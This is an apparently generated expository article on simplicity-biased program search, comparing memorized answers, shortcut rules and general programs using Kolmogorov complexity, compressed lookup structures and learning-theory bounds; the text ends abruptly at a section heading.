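# Simplicity-biased program search: memorized answers versus general competence

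## Searching for a program that passes a test

In program search, a computer goes through candidate programs in a fixed order and returns the first one that passes a test. A fixed test is a finite list of questions with an answer key, settled before the search begins. The search has a simplicity bias if it tries short programs first, or programs that are simple by some other measure. An exhaustive search of this kind is far beyond any real computer except for very small programs, and researchers study it mainly as an ideal case. Young (2026) explains in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that it can help to understand a computational problem by first seeing how one would solve it with unlimited computing power.

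Passing the test doesn't show whether the program found by the search can answer any question of the kind the test sampled, or only reproduces the answer key and fails on everything else.

### An unlimited computer

In November 2020 Yitz, a user of the forum LessWrong, posted a short story titled *What could one do with truly unlimited computational power*. In it, someone finds a black laptop on the porch. The laptop runs any program at any finite speed the owner types in and shows the output after one minute.

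One reply proposed writing a set of test cases, generating every program shorter than about 100 megabytes, and keeping the shortest, fastest one that passes them all. (A hundred megabytes is 800 million bits, so the number of candidates has about 240 million digits.) Asking for the shortest program was meant to rule out a hash table, which stores each input beside its output and looks the output up. Asking for the fastest was meant to rule out programs that are usable only on a machine with unlimited computing power. But the reply's author conceded that with little data the smallest, fastest program might still be a hash table, and wondered about scoring programs by how much simpler they are than the data.

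Shortness and speed can also conflict. A hash table is one of the fastest programs because looking up an answer takes about the same time whether the question was easy or hard. Selecting for speed therefore favours the program that selecting for shortness should exclude, and using both criteria requires a way to weigh bits of program length against steps of running time. One way is Levin cost, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length.

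Some programs never halt, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. Another reply to Yitz avoided this problem by running every program shorter than some length X for a time Y and keeping the one whose outputs come closest to the right ones, which takes computing time proportional to Y times 2 to the power of X. In Python or C, some candidates would also pass by corrupting the testing software, so the proposal needs a language in which a program can only read a question and print an answer.

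### Three ways to pass an addition test

Suppose the test consists of ten additions:

| Question | Answer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 34 | 46 | 51 + 38 | 89 |
| 21 + 57 | 78 | 14 + 73 | 87 |
| 40 + 19 | 59 | 26 + 42 | 68 |
| 33 + 25 | 58 | 70 + 16 | 86 |
| 62 + 17 | 79 | 45 + 31 | 76 |

In every one of them the units add up to nine or less, and so do the tens. Nobody ever has to carry.

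A memorizing program passes by encoding the answers. The plainest kind is a lookup table, which stores all ten questions with their answers. A thriftier one can leave out part of each question. The ten first numbers all differ, so it is enough to store which answer goes with which first number. In Python, with `a` and `b` standing for the two numbers, that is:

```
{12:46,21:78,40:59,33:58,62:79,51:89,14:87,26:68,70:86,45:76}[a]
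```

Asked for 12 + 35, this program returns 46, and asked for 13 + 34 it stops with an error.

A shortcut rule stores no individual answers. Here the obvious one is to add each column separately and keep only the last digit of each sum:

```
(a//10+b//10)%10*10+(a+b)%10
```

A program that adds each column separately and drops any carry gets all ten test questions right. On 27 + 35 it gives 52 instead of 62, because it doesn't carry the one to the tens column. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, 1,980 need no carry, so the program is right on about 24% of them.

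The general program is `a+b`, which is right on all 8,100.

All three programs get the same score on the test. The shortcut rule would fail any added question with a carry, and the table would fail almost any new question. If the ten test questions were drawn at random from the 8,100, none would have a carry only about once in 1.3 million draws, but a teacher writing a first worksheet would leave carries out on purpose.

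### Measuring the length of a program

Determining which of these programs a search finds first requires a way to measure them. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines a program as any input to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine and serves as a general-purpose programming language. A program's description length is the number of bits it contains when written in a specified language.

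The theory's one condition on the language is that valid programs must form a prefix-free code, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Bédard illustrates this with codes for four letters. If A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111, a reader can split 0111010110 only into A, D, A, B, C, and knows that each letter has ended as soon as its last bit arrives. If A is instead 10, B is 110, C is 1 and D is 0, the string 110 could be B, CA or CCD. Real programming languages meet the condition in effect, since they have instructions that mark where a program begins and ends.

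The prefix-free condition keeps the total weight of all programs finite. The length prior gives a program of $l$ bits the weight $2^{-l}$, which is the chance of producing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore weighs 1,024 times as much. If every string of bits counted as a program, the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ would each have weight $2^{-n}$, so each length would contribute a total of 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. For a prefix-free code the sum is at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. The proof assigns to each program all the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with that program. A program of $l$ bits then occupies an interval of length $2^{-l}$. Two of these intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which cannot happen in a prefix-free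 code, so together they fit into an interval of length 1. In the four-letter code they fill it exactly: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on these weights in the 1960s. His prior favours an output if short programs produce it and also if many programs produce it, as Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. A search that returns a single program differs in that it uses only length. It returns the passing program with the greatest weight, which is the shortest, and needs a further rule to break ties. Bédard's rule, for example, picks the program with the least running time.

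The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. Another comes from tossing a coin, and with extremely high probability its shortest program does little more than quote the sequence in full. The conditional version is more useful for tests. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes it as $K(x|y)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input. If $y$ is the list of questions and $x$ the list of answers, any program that passes the test can be put inside a loop over the questions to print all the answers. No passing program can therefore be shorter than $K(x|y)$ by more than the few bits that the loop takes.

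No program can compute the complexity $K$ of every string. Bédard's proof assumes that one exists and uses it to build a second program, which searches through all strings until it finds one with complexity above some bound $B$, then prints it. The second program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number $B$, which takes about $2\log_2 B$ bits. For a large enough $B$, the total is less than $B$ bits, which is a contradiction because no program that short can print the string. Even the laptop in Yitz's story would therefore need a time limit, and would return the shortest program that passes the test within it.

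### What a change of language does

In Python, the general program for the addition test, `a+b`, is 3 characters long, the shortcut rule is 28, and the table is 64. A search through Python expressions in order of length would find `a+b` long before the other two.

That holds in Python because addition is built in. Another language might work on single digits and have an instruction that returns the last digit of the sum of two digits. The shortcut rule would then be that instruction applied to each column. The general program would also need code to detect when a column overflows and carry a one to the left, so it would be longer and the search would return the shortcut rule. Neth makes the same point with a sequence that begins with ten zeros. "Print zeros forever" and "print ten zeros, then ones forever" both fit, and which is simpler depends on the language's primitive operations.

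A language can also favour the table. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to construct such a language by copying an ordinary one with a single change, which makes one very short program run a long program of the designer's choice. If the long program is the table of ten answers, memorizing becomes the shortest way to pass the test. So any of the three kinds can win on the same ten questions, depending on the language.

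What keeps the theory from dissolving at this point is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c.$$

The proof uses an interpreter. Putting an interpreter for $B$, written in $A$, in front of a program in $B$ gives a program in $A$ that does the same thing. The new program is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every program. The same argument works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

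The same argument applies to programs that answer questions. Changing the language changes the lengths of the shortest memorizing program and the shortest general program by at most $c$ bits each, so the difference between them changes by at most $2c$. If the memorizing program is more than $2c$ bits longer than the general one in one language, it is also longer in the other. A longer test usually lengthens the memorizing program but not the general one, so for any two given languages, the general program is usually shorter in both once the test is long enough.

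The theorem is almost no help for short tests. In a 1965 passage quoted in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004), Kolmogorov guessed that complexities measured in reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is small enough to give the text of *War and Peace* a well-defined complexity, but ten two-digit answers come to only about 66 bits. Nor is there a bound on $c$ across all languages. In the language with the built-in table, the interpreter has to contain the table, so $c$ grows with the answer key that the designer hid there. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the same difficulty for prediction, where after a short sequence one can always choose a universal machine that predicts whatever continuation one likes.

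Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" language that would exclude the doctored ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring a language to have a short interpreter in some reference language, but objects that this only moves the choice to the reference language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* proposes placing a large body of prior knowledge before the short sequence, so that the combined sequence is long and the choice of machine loses most of its influence.

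A simpler precaution for program search is to use a language that was complete before anyone wrote the test. This removes the worst case, because the language's designer cannot have hidden the answer key in it. It does not rule out shortcut rules, because an ordinary language may happen to have one among its primitives. Python's `^` operator, for example, in effect adds numbers in binary without carrying. On the single question 12 + 34, `a^b` gives the correct answer, 46, and is exactly as short as `a+b`. Adding the question 21 + 57 rules out `a^b`, which gives 44 instead of 78.

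### Which kind is cheapest

Suppose we fix a language, a test of $n$ questions, and a measure of program complexity, which may be length alone or length plus some penalty for running time. Among the programs that pass, let $M$ be the complexity of the simplest memorizing program, $S$ that of the simplest shortcut rule, and $G$ that of the simplest general program. The search returns whichever kind has the lowest complexity, so the problem is to determine which of $M$, $S$, and $G$ is smallest.

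The three penalties respond differently to a longer test. $M$ tends to rise with every question, because the program must encode one more answer. $G$ stays the same if the penalty depends only on length. $S$ stays the same until the test includes a question that the simplest shortcut rule gets wrong, then jumps to the penalty for the next simplest rule that still fits, if there is one. Penalizing running time can reverse the order of $M$ and $G$, because a table is quick and a general procedure may be slow. If the answer key contains an error, no general program passes, because a program that answers every question correctly cannot match a wrong answer.

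## How many bits it takes to memorize the answers

When a search measures programs by length alone, the length $M$ of the shortest memorizing program depends mainly on whether it has to store the questions. For example, a test might have 1,000 yes/no questions, each 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of text), with 100 whose answer is yes. A plain lookup table takes 1,000 × (1,000 + 1) = 1,001,000 bits, of which only 1,000 are answers, and the program also needs a short routine to search the table.

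### Compressing the table

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, worked out how small a lookup table can be while still counting as one. A program counts as a lookup table here if it stores a representation of each question and its answer, and searches the stored questions for the one it has received. The representations can be short codewords. An encoder turns the incoming question into its codeword, the program finds that codeword in the table, and a decoder turns the codeword stored beside it into the answer.

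Suppose the table has $m$ entries, half of them questions and half answers. String $i$ occurs $n_i$ times among them, and its codeword has $l_i$ bits, so the table takes $\sum_i n_i l_i$ bits. For the program to tell where each codeword ends, the lengths must satisfy Kraft's inequality, $\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1$. The shortest table uses up the whole allowance, so the sum equals 1. Minimizing the length under that constraint makes $2^{-l_i}$ proportional to $n_i$, so that frequent strings get short codewords. Since the $n_i$ add up to $m$, it follows that $2^{-l_i} = n_i/m$, or $l_i = \log_2(m/n_i)$. The minimum length is therefore

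$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2\frac{m}{n_i} = m\,H(P),$$

where $P$ gives each string the probability $p_i = n_i/m$, and $H(P) = \sum_i p_i \log_2(1/p_i)$ is its entropy, the average number of bits per entry.

Harwood applies this to a black box that contains a program of a million bits and seems to append a thousand zeros to any string. If the tester picks questions so that no string occurs twice among the questions and answers, every $n_i$ is 1 and the table needs at least $m \log_2 m$ bits. This minimum reaches a million bits when $m$ is about 63,000, which means 31,500 questions. If the box answers more questions than that correctly, it does not contain a table, though it might still contain a shortcut rule. Ruling out a table takes fewer questions when the answers vary, because a table can give short codewords to answers that recur.

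The formula leaves out the encoder and the decoder, so a real table can be far longer than the formula gives. For 100 strings of a billion bits each, with answers of the same length, a plain table takes 200 billion bits. If all 200 strings differ, the formula gives 200 × log₂ 200, or about 1,529 bits. The decoder has to contain the rest of the information unless the answers have some pattern.

The formula also assumes a single code for both columns. With separate codes for questions and answers, each table entry takes one bit less, and the black-box example needs about 33,300 questions instead of 31,500.

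For the test of 1,000 yes/no questions, the formula gives about 12,400 bits. About 11,000 of them are still used for the questions' codewords, at roughly 11 bits each.

### Leaving out the questions

A program can do without those codewords if it can calculate from a question which row of the table holds the answer. A minimal perfect hash function does this by giving each of the test's $n$ questions a different number from 1 to $n$. *Modern Minimal Perfect Hashing* (Lehmann, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a function needs at least about 1.443 bits per question for a large set, however long the questions are, and that practical versions use 1.444. The function can be this small because it doesn't have to recognize the questions. It assigns a number to any string outside the test too, and the program then returns whatever answer is in that row.

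Numbering the 1,000 questions takes about 1,440 bits, and storing the answers takes another 1,000. The total is about a fifth of the minimum for a table, even though the program computes nothing about what the questions mean. Harwood's formula bounds the size of tables, which store a codeword for every question, but a program can memorize the answers without storing any codewords.

### Memorizing with a seed

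Even the numbering is unnecessary. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, proved that for any $n$ different questions of $b$ bits each, $k$ of them with the answer yes and the rest with the answer no, some program gives all $n$ answers and has a length of at most

$$n\,H(k/n) + 3\log_2 n + \log_2 b + O(1).$$

Here $H(\alpha) = \alpha\log_2\frac{1}{\alpha} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that is yes with probability $\alpha$. It is 1 bit if half the answers are yes, 0.469 bits if a tenth are, and 0.081 bits if a hundredth are. The $O(1)$ is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the test. For the 1,000 questions with 100 yeses, the other terms add up to 469 + 30 + 10 = 509 bits.

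The program relies on a seeded hash function, which takes a number called the seed together with a question and returns yes or no. One can picture the function as a huge grid with a row for every seed and a column for every possible question of $b$ bits, including all those that are not on the test. Suppose we fill the grid at random, tossing for each entry a coin that lands on yes with probability $k/n$. A row passes the test if its entries in the test's $n$ columns match the answer key, which has a probability of

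$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-k} = 2^{-nH(k/n)}.$$

With ten questions and five yeses, one row in 1,024 passes on average. A grid with many more than $2^{nH(k/n)}$ rows will almost certainly contain a passing row, and its seed is only slightly longer than $nH(k/n)$ bits.

The same grid has to work for every test of this size, because otherwise the program would also have to specify which grid to use. Manoj and Srebro make the seed $r = nH(k/n) + \log_2 n + \log_2 b + 1$ bits long. The chance that none of the $2^r$ rows in a random grid passes a given test is then less than $e^{-2nb}$. There are at most $2^{nb}$ ways to choose the questions and $2^n$ ways to place the yeses, so there are at most $2^{n+nb}$ possible tests. The chance that a random grid fails on at least one of them is below $2^{n+nb}e^{-2nb}$, which is less than 1. So at least one grid has a passing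 row for every test.

This argument shows that a suitable grid exists without identifying one. The program therefore includes a routine that tries every possible grid in a fixed order and stops at the first suitable one. The code for this routine is the same length for every test. Manoj and Srebro put that length at under 1,000 bits in compressed Python or C++. The program also contains the numbers $n$ and $k$, which take about $2\log_2 n$ bits, and the seed.

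Running it would take astronomically long, because a grid has $2^{r+b}$ entries and there are $2^{2^{r+b}}$ grids to go through. For a test of just ten 20-bit questions with five yeses, the seed has 19 bits and the grid has about 550 billion entries, so the number of possible grids has about 165 billion digits.

The construction's length, though, is close to the shortest possible for most answer keys. There are roughly $2^{nH(k/n)}$ ways to distribute $k$ yeses over $n$ questions, and each program produces only one set of answers, so most answer keys need a program of about $nH(k/n)$ bits. The term $\log_2 b$ in the bound is also necessary. There are fewer than $b$ programs shorter than $\log_2 b$ bits, so the list of their yes/no outputs on any one question has fewer than $b$ bits. There are $2^b$ possible questions, so two questions must produce the same list. If the correct answer to one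 is yes and to the other no, none of these programs can pass a test that contains both.

Manoj and Srebro knew of no efficient function that could replace the search through grids. Harel, Hoza and colleagues constructed one, a neural network, in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024). It has 14 layers, and its weights are all 0 or 1. To memorize the answers, it needs about $nH(k/n)$ weights, plus a number that grows with the square of the question length. The total is therefore little more than $nH(k/n)$ only when the test has far more questions than that square.

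A long seed is also hard to find. A seed is usually the number of times a construction had to start over, so a 469-bit seed would take on the order of $2^{469}$ attempts. *Combined Search and Encoding for Seeds* (2025) explains that fast algorithms therefore have seeds of a few bits to a few bytes, and that some data structures divide their input into small groups, each with its own seed.

### Short programs with fast lookup

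Retrieval data structures, also known as static functions, come close to the same length and are fast to build and use. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) opens with the example of $n$ first names, where the structure must tell girls' names from boys' names but may return anything for a name outside the list. Any structure needs at least $n$ bits in the worst case, even with access to the list of names. The best earlier method that didn't store the names took about $1.23n$ bits, and Dietzfelbinger and Pagh reduced this to $n$ plus a term that becomes negligible relative to $n$ as $n$ grows.

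The obvious approach is to let a hash function pick a memory cell for each name and to store the answer there, but sooner or later two names with different answers get the same cell. A retrieval structure avoids this by spreading each answer over several cells. Suppose there are three cells, and the hash function sends Anna to cells 1 and 2, Boris to cells 2 and 3, and Clara to all three. The answer for a name is the exclusive or (XOR) of its cells, which is 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. With 1 for a girl and 0 for a boy, the cells $z_1, z_2, z_3$ must satisfy

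$$z_1 \oplus z_2 = 1,\qquad z_2 \oplus z_3 = 0,\qquad z_1 \oplus z_2 \oplus z_3 = 1.$$

The solution is 1, 0, 0. These three bits give the right answer for all three names without storing any of the names. If the hash function maps David to cells 1 and 3, the structure returns 1, which wrongly labels him a girl.

When the equations have no solution, the builder tries another hash function. If there are as many cells as names and each name uses a random selection of cells, a solution exists about 29% of the time, but every lookup has to go through all the cells. Lookups are much faster if each name uses only a few. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh's construction needs about 12% more cells than names when each name uses three cells, and about 0.4% more when each uses six. *Ribbon* (Dietzfelbinger, Dillinger and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the cells for a name within one short stretch of memory and puts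 names that don't fit into a second, smaller structure. In experiments this took well under 1% more space than the theoretical minimum and was faster than most competing methods.

Fast lookup does require extra space when the answers are long. Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2025) proved in *Static Retrieval Revisited* that if each answer is about as long as a machine word (the unit a processor handles in one step), a structure whose lookup time doesn't grow with the test must use extra bits in proportion to the number of questions.

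Memorizing the answers takes fewer bits when some answers are more common than others, as *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) describes. If 95% of a set of web addresses carry the label "good", 4% "AI slop" and 1% "phishing", a compressed structure can take as little as 0.32 bits per address. For the test with 100 yeses, the program can store a three-bit hash value, called a fingerprint, for each yes question. It answers no to any question whose fingerprint doesn't match. All 100 yes questions match, and so do about 112 of the 900 others by chance. A second retrieval structure stores a one-bit answer for each of these 212 questions. The total is about 300 + 212 = 512 bits, nearly as few as with the seeded hash function.

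The lengths for this test, leaving out the fixed part of each program's code, are roughly:

| Method | Bits |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1,001,000 |
| Shortest exact record of questions and answers, if the questions are random | 992,000 |
| Harwood's minimum for a table, without encoder and decoder | 12,400 |
| Minimal perfect hash function and a list of answers | 2,440 |
| Retrieval structure | 1,000 |
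| Retrieval structure with fingerprints | 512 |
| Seeded hash function | 509 |

The gap between tables and other memorizing programs widens on longer tests. By Harwood's formula, a table of a million bits can hold the answers to at most about 53,500 yes/no questions if half the answers are yes. A retrieval structure of the same size can hold the answers to about 990,000.

### Between a table and a calculation

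A commenter on Harwood's post objected that tables and calculations lie on a spectrum. One example was a program that takes $x \bmod N$, the remainder when $x$ is divided by $N$, and looks it up in a table. Harwood accepted that there are hybrids but replied that in a table one can point to the row for any particular question, and that compression preserves this. Taking a remainder doesn't preserve it, because many questions then share a row. For instance, a program can compute $(x \bmod 10)^2$ by taking the last digit of $x$ and looking up its square in a table of ten rows. The program has a fixed length and is right for every whole number, so Harwood counts it as computing the function.

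Another commenter asked what happens if the program applies a hash function to the question before the lookup. Harwood answered that a program below the bound must contain some feature that captures something nontrivial about the function it computes. Retrieval structures are a counterexample. The one for first names can be far below the bound, yet the cells its hash function assigns don't depend on whether a name is a girl's or a boy's, and the method works just as well for random answers.

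A better criterion is whether the program has to grow with the test. The table of ten squares stays the same size however many numbers the test contains, whereas a retrieval structure needs about one more bit for each extra yes/no question. This criterion also settles another of the commenters' cases, a program that can find the right answer only by checking every candidate. Such a program may be very slow, but it doesn't get longer with the test, so it is general if its check is always correct.

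Some programs do both, and how much they grow with each answer depends on how well their general part predicts it. Hermann and colleagues combine a trained model, which estimates the probability of each possible answer, with a retrieval structure that stores what the program needs to correct the model. If the model gives the right answer a probability of $p$, storing that answer ideally takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.015 bits at $p = 0.99$. The model's size also counts towards the total, so a simple model usually works best for small and medium-sized data sets. On a set of web addresses labelled "phishing" or "good" in similar numbers, the combination took 0.053 bits per address, while a compressed structure without a model would need at least 0.99.

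## When the shortest passing program is the general one

Suppose a search returns the shortest program that passes the test, and every answer in the key is correct. The general program then passes, so the returned program's length is at most $G$, the length of the general program, regardless of how many questions there are or who chose them. The search can return a memorizing program or a shortcut rule only if it matches the whole key and is no longer than the general program.

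Epstein (2022), in *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers*, proved a version of this inequality that also covers uncertain answers. On average, the length of the shortest program that fits the key is at most the length of the true rule plus the conditional entropy of the answers, the number of bits of uncertainty left in them once the questions are known. If the key is correct, the questions determine the answers, so this entropy is zero.

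### The break-even size

Suppose a test has $n$ yes/no questions, and the answer to half of them is yes. Suppose also that the general program is 10,000 bits long and takes 50 steps per question. A memorizing program needs about one bit per answer plus lookup code. If that code takes 1,000 bits, the program is $n + 1{,}000$ bits long. Suppose it takes 5 steps per question, though the search does not penalize steps yet.

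The memorizing program is shorter when $n + 1{,}000 < 10{,}000$, so the two programs are the same length at about 9,000 questions. For a test of 2,000 questions, the memorizing program is 3,000 bits long, so the general program cannot be the shortest one that passes. For a test of 20,000 questions, the memorizing program is 21,000 bits long, more than twice the length of the general program.

The break-even size depends on how many bits each answer takes to store. If only a tenth of the answers are yes, each takes 0.469 bits on average, and the break-even size rises to about 19,200 questions. If a hundredth are yes, it is about 111,000. If each answer is one of 1,024 equally common values, it takes 10 bits, and 900 questions are enough. If the general program is shorter than the lookup code alone, it is shorter than this kind of memorizing program even for a single question. A very small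 test can then be enough, as in a 1990s experiment where Jürgen Schmidhuber's search found a general solution from three examples.

### Shortcut rules

A longer test eliminates a shortcut rule only if it includes a question that the rule gets wrong. In a test on identifying leap years, for example, the rule "divisible by 4" is wrong for three years in every 400, such as 1900 and 2100, which are divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the tester draws years at random from a 400-year cycle, this rule passes a test of 100 questions 47% of the time and a test of 1,000 about one time in 1,900.

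A program's error is the probability that it gets a question wrong when the tester draws one at random. A program with an error above $\varepsilon$ answers all of $n$ independently drawn questions correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 9,000 questions, this bound is about $5 \times 10^{-40}$.

This would be enough for a single program picked in advance, but the search tries all of them. There are $2^l$ strings of $l$ bits, so the number of programs with at most $s$ bits is at most $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^s$, which is less than $2^{s+1}$. For $s = 10{,}000$ that allows about $4 \times 10^{3010}$ candidates, and some of them could easily pass by luck.

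The chance that at least one program with at most $s$ bits and an error above $\varepsilon$ passes is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is less than $2^{s+1}(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Since $1-\varepsilon \le e^{-\varepsilon}$, this is below a chosen limit $\delta$ whenever

$$n \ge \frac{(s+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Aaronson (2011) attributes this theorem to Leslie Valiant, who founded the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning in 1984, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. The inequality at the start of this section limits the winning program to 10,000 bits, so we can set $s = 10{,}000$. For an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, the test needs (6,932 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 694,000 questions.

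Almost all of these questions are needed because there are so many candidate programs. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% takes only 921 more. Halving the allowed error doubles the number of questions, and no finite test can guarantee zero error. Even with 694,000 questions, the shortest passing program might not be the general one. It could be a rule like "divisible by 4", whose error of 0.75% is within the limit.

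For the 10,000-bit example, the bound allows the following errors at 99% confidence:

| Questions passed | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|
| 9,000 | 54% |
| 20,000 | 29% |
| 50,000 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 6.7% |
| 694,000 | 1% |

The bound is therefore useless at the break-even size, since it guarantees nothing better than the 50% error of a coin toss. A program that memorizes every answer is now too long to be the shortest one that passes, but the bound doesn't yet exclude a short rule that happens to fit all 9,000 questions.

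Part of this gap exists because the bound is loose. Many of the $2^{10{,}001}$ strings are not valid programs, and many others do the same thing as a shorter one, but the bound counts each of them separately. Another part exists because a program can combine a shortcut rule with memorized corrections. Suppose a 5,000-bit rule answers 99% of questions correctly. Storing corrections for the rest takes about 0.081 bits per test question, plus 1,000 bits of lookup code. The corrected rule passes the test and is shorter than the general program up to about 49,500 questions, but it still gets one or two new questions in a hundred wrong. So if such a rule exists, the general program cannot be the shortest passing program until the test is more than five times the break-even size.

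### A guarantee from the winner's own length

The calculation so far requires the length of the general program, which a tester usually doesn't know. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that instead uses the length of the program found. The bound divides the permitted risk of failure $\delta$ among all programs according to the length prior, so longer programs get smaller shares.

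For a program of $l$ bits that passes every question, this gives an error of at most $(l \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. If a search returns a 2,000-bit program after 100,000 questions, its error is at most 1.4% with 99% confidence. Goldblum and colleagues state a weaker form that also covers programs that get some test questions wrong. With that form, it would take about 35 million questions to show that a 10,000-bit program's overall accuracy is within one percentage point of its test score.

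Wilson (2025) concludes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a program that fits the data well and has low complexity is guaranteed to generalize, even if the search covers all possible programs.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that such results do not prove that simple programs are better. They say the guarantee comes from the number of candidate programs and would be the same for an equally small collection of very complicated ones. They quote Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental".

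The derivation above supports them, because it uses length only to show that there are fewer than $2^{10{,}001}$ candidates. Any other list of that many programs would work as well, provided it was fixed before the questions were drawn. Limiting length produces such a list, but whether the list contains a good program depends on the task and the programming language. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) goes further and argues that simplicity has no causal influence on generalization. On this view, programs generalize when they place weak constraints on what can happen, and shortness seems to cause generalization only if the language gives weak constraints short forms.

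Counting candidates also explains why the unit has to be bits. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the curves $\sin \alpha x$, which have a single adjustable number, $\alpha$. For any number of questions, one can choose points on the line so that each pattern of yes and no answers at those points is matched by some value of $\alpha$. The digits of $\alpha$ store the answers, so a count of bits includes them, even though $\alpha$ is only one parameter.

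### Learning to recognize primes

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) extend the counting argument to neural networks in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*. The layers of their networks compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero. A network's description length is the number of symbols needed to write down its weights, using a shorthand for repeated passages.

Any program written in a small language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, simple conditions and loops can be turned into a neural network. Each variable becomes a node, and each statement becomes a few layers. To check whether $x$ is zero, for instance, the network computes $\sigma(x+1) + \sigma(x-1) - 2\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The result is 1 for $x = 0$ and 0 for every other whole number.

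Loops are harder, because a network of this kind cannot go back to an earlier layer. Chatterjee and Sudijono copy the layers inside the loop $B + 1$ times, where $B$ is the largest value that any variable can take, and use a counter to cancel the effect of unneeded copies. The copies are identical, so the description contains the layers once and the number of repetitions. A program with $L$ statements and $V$ variables becomes a network whose description length is at most a constant times $L^3V^2\ln B$.

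One of their programs tests whether a number is prime by multiplying all pairs of smaller numbers and comparing each product with it. The program has 11 statements and 9 variables, and $B = N^2$ for numbers up to $N$. Three of its loops are nested, so for numbers up to 1,000 the network has more than $10^{18}$ layers, even though its description is short.

Suppose we draw $n$ random numbers between 1 and $N$, label each as prime or not, and search for the shortest network that fits all the labels, using no other information about primes. This network can be no longer than the one made from the primality program, and the number of networks up to that length is limited. By the same reasoning as before, the average error on new numbers is at most of order $(\ln N)/n$.

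A network with a small error can still miss many primes, because primes are rare. About one in $\ln N$ of the numbers up to $N$ is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error of only about $1/\ln N$. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so this network's error there is 7.8%. A network with an error of 1% is wrong on 10,000 of the numbers up to a million, and if these are all primes, it misses 13% of the primes. Only an error far below $1/\ln N$ guarantees that a network is right on nearly all primes. The bound on the error is of order $(\ln N)/n$, so it guarantees this only if $n$ is much larger than $(\ln N)^2$.

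The requirement on $n$ is weaker when "yes" is a more common answer. If the question is whether a number is the sum of two squares, $n$ must be much larger than $(\ln N)^{3/2}$. If the question is whether three numbers can be the sides of a triangle, which is true of half of all triples, $n$ only has to be much larger than $\ln N$.

These formulas leave out large constants. For the primality program, $L^3V^2$ is 107,811, and for numbers up to a million, $L^3V^2 \ln B$ is about 3 million. This must still be multiplied by a constant that Chatterjee and Sudijono don't calculate. Unless that constant is well below 1, the theorem requires more examples than there are numbers in the range. The theorem becomes informative for much larger ranges, because the product is still only about 50 million for numbers of up to 100 digits. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that a tighter analysis would reduce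 the dependence on $L$ and $V$, since most of the weights are zero.

The theorem provides no way to find the shortest network except trying them all, and in general there may be no fast way. Aaronson describes programs made of a public routine and a secret seed, whose answers look random to any fast algorithm without the seed. Such a program can be short and fit the test perfectly, but if modern cryptography is secure, no fast method can learn to predict its answers from examples.

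Researchers have had some success on small problems. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) searched for networks that balance a short description against accuracy. The networks learned addition and several artificial languages, including one whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Some were small enough for the team to prove them correct for every possible input. For the language of a's and b's, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that the exactly correct network is not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with the standard penalties on large weights. It is an optimum when description length replaces those penalties. But *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports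 that limits on the search kept the earlier method from learning the language of correctly nested brackets of two kinds.

### Questions from another source

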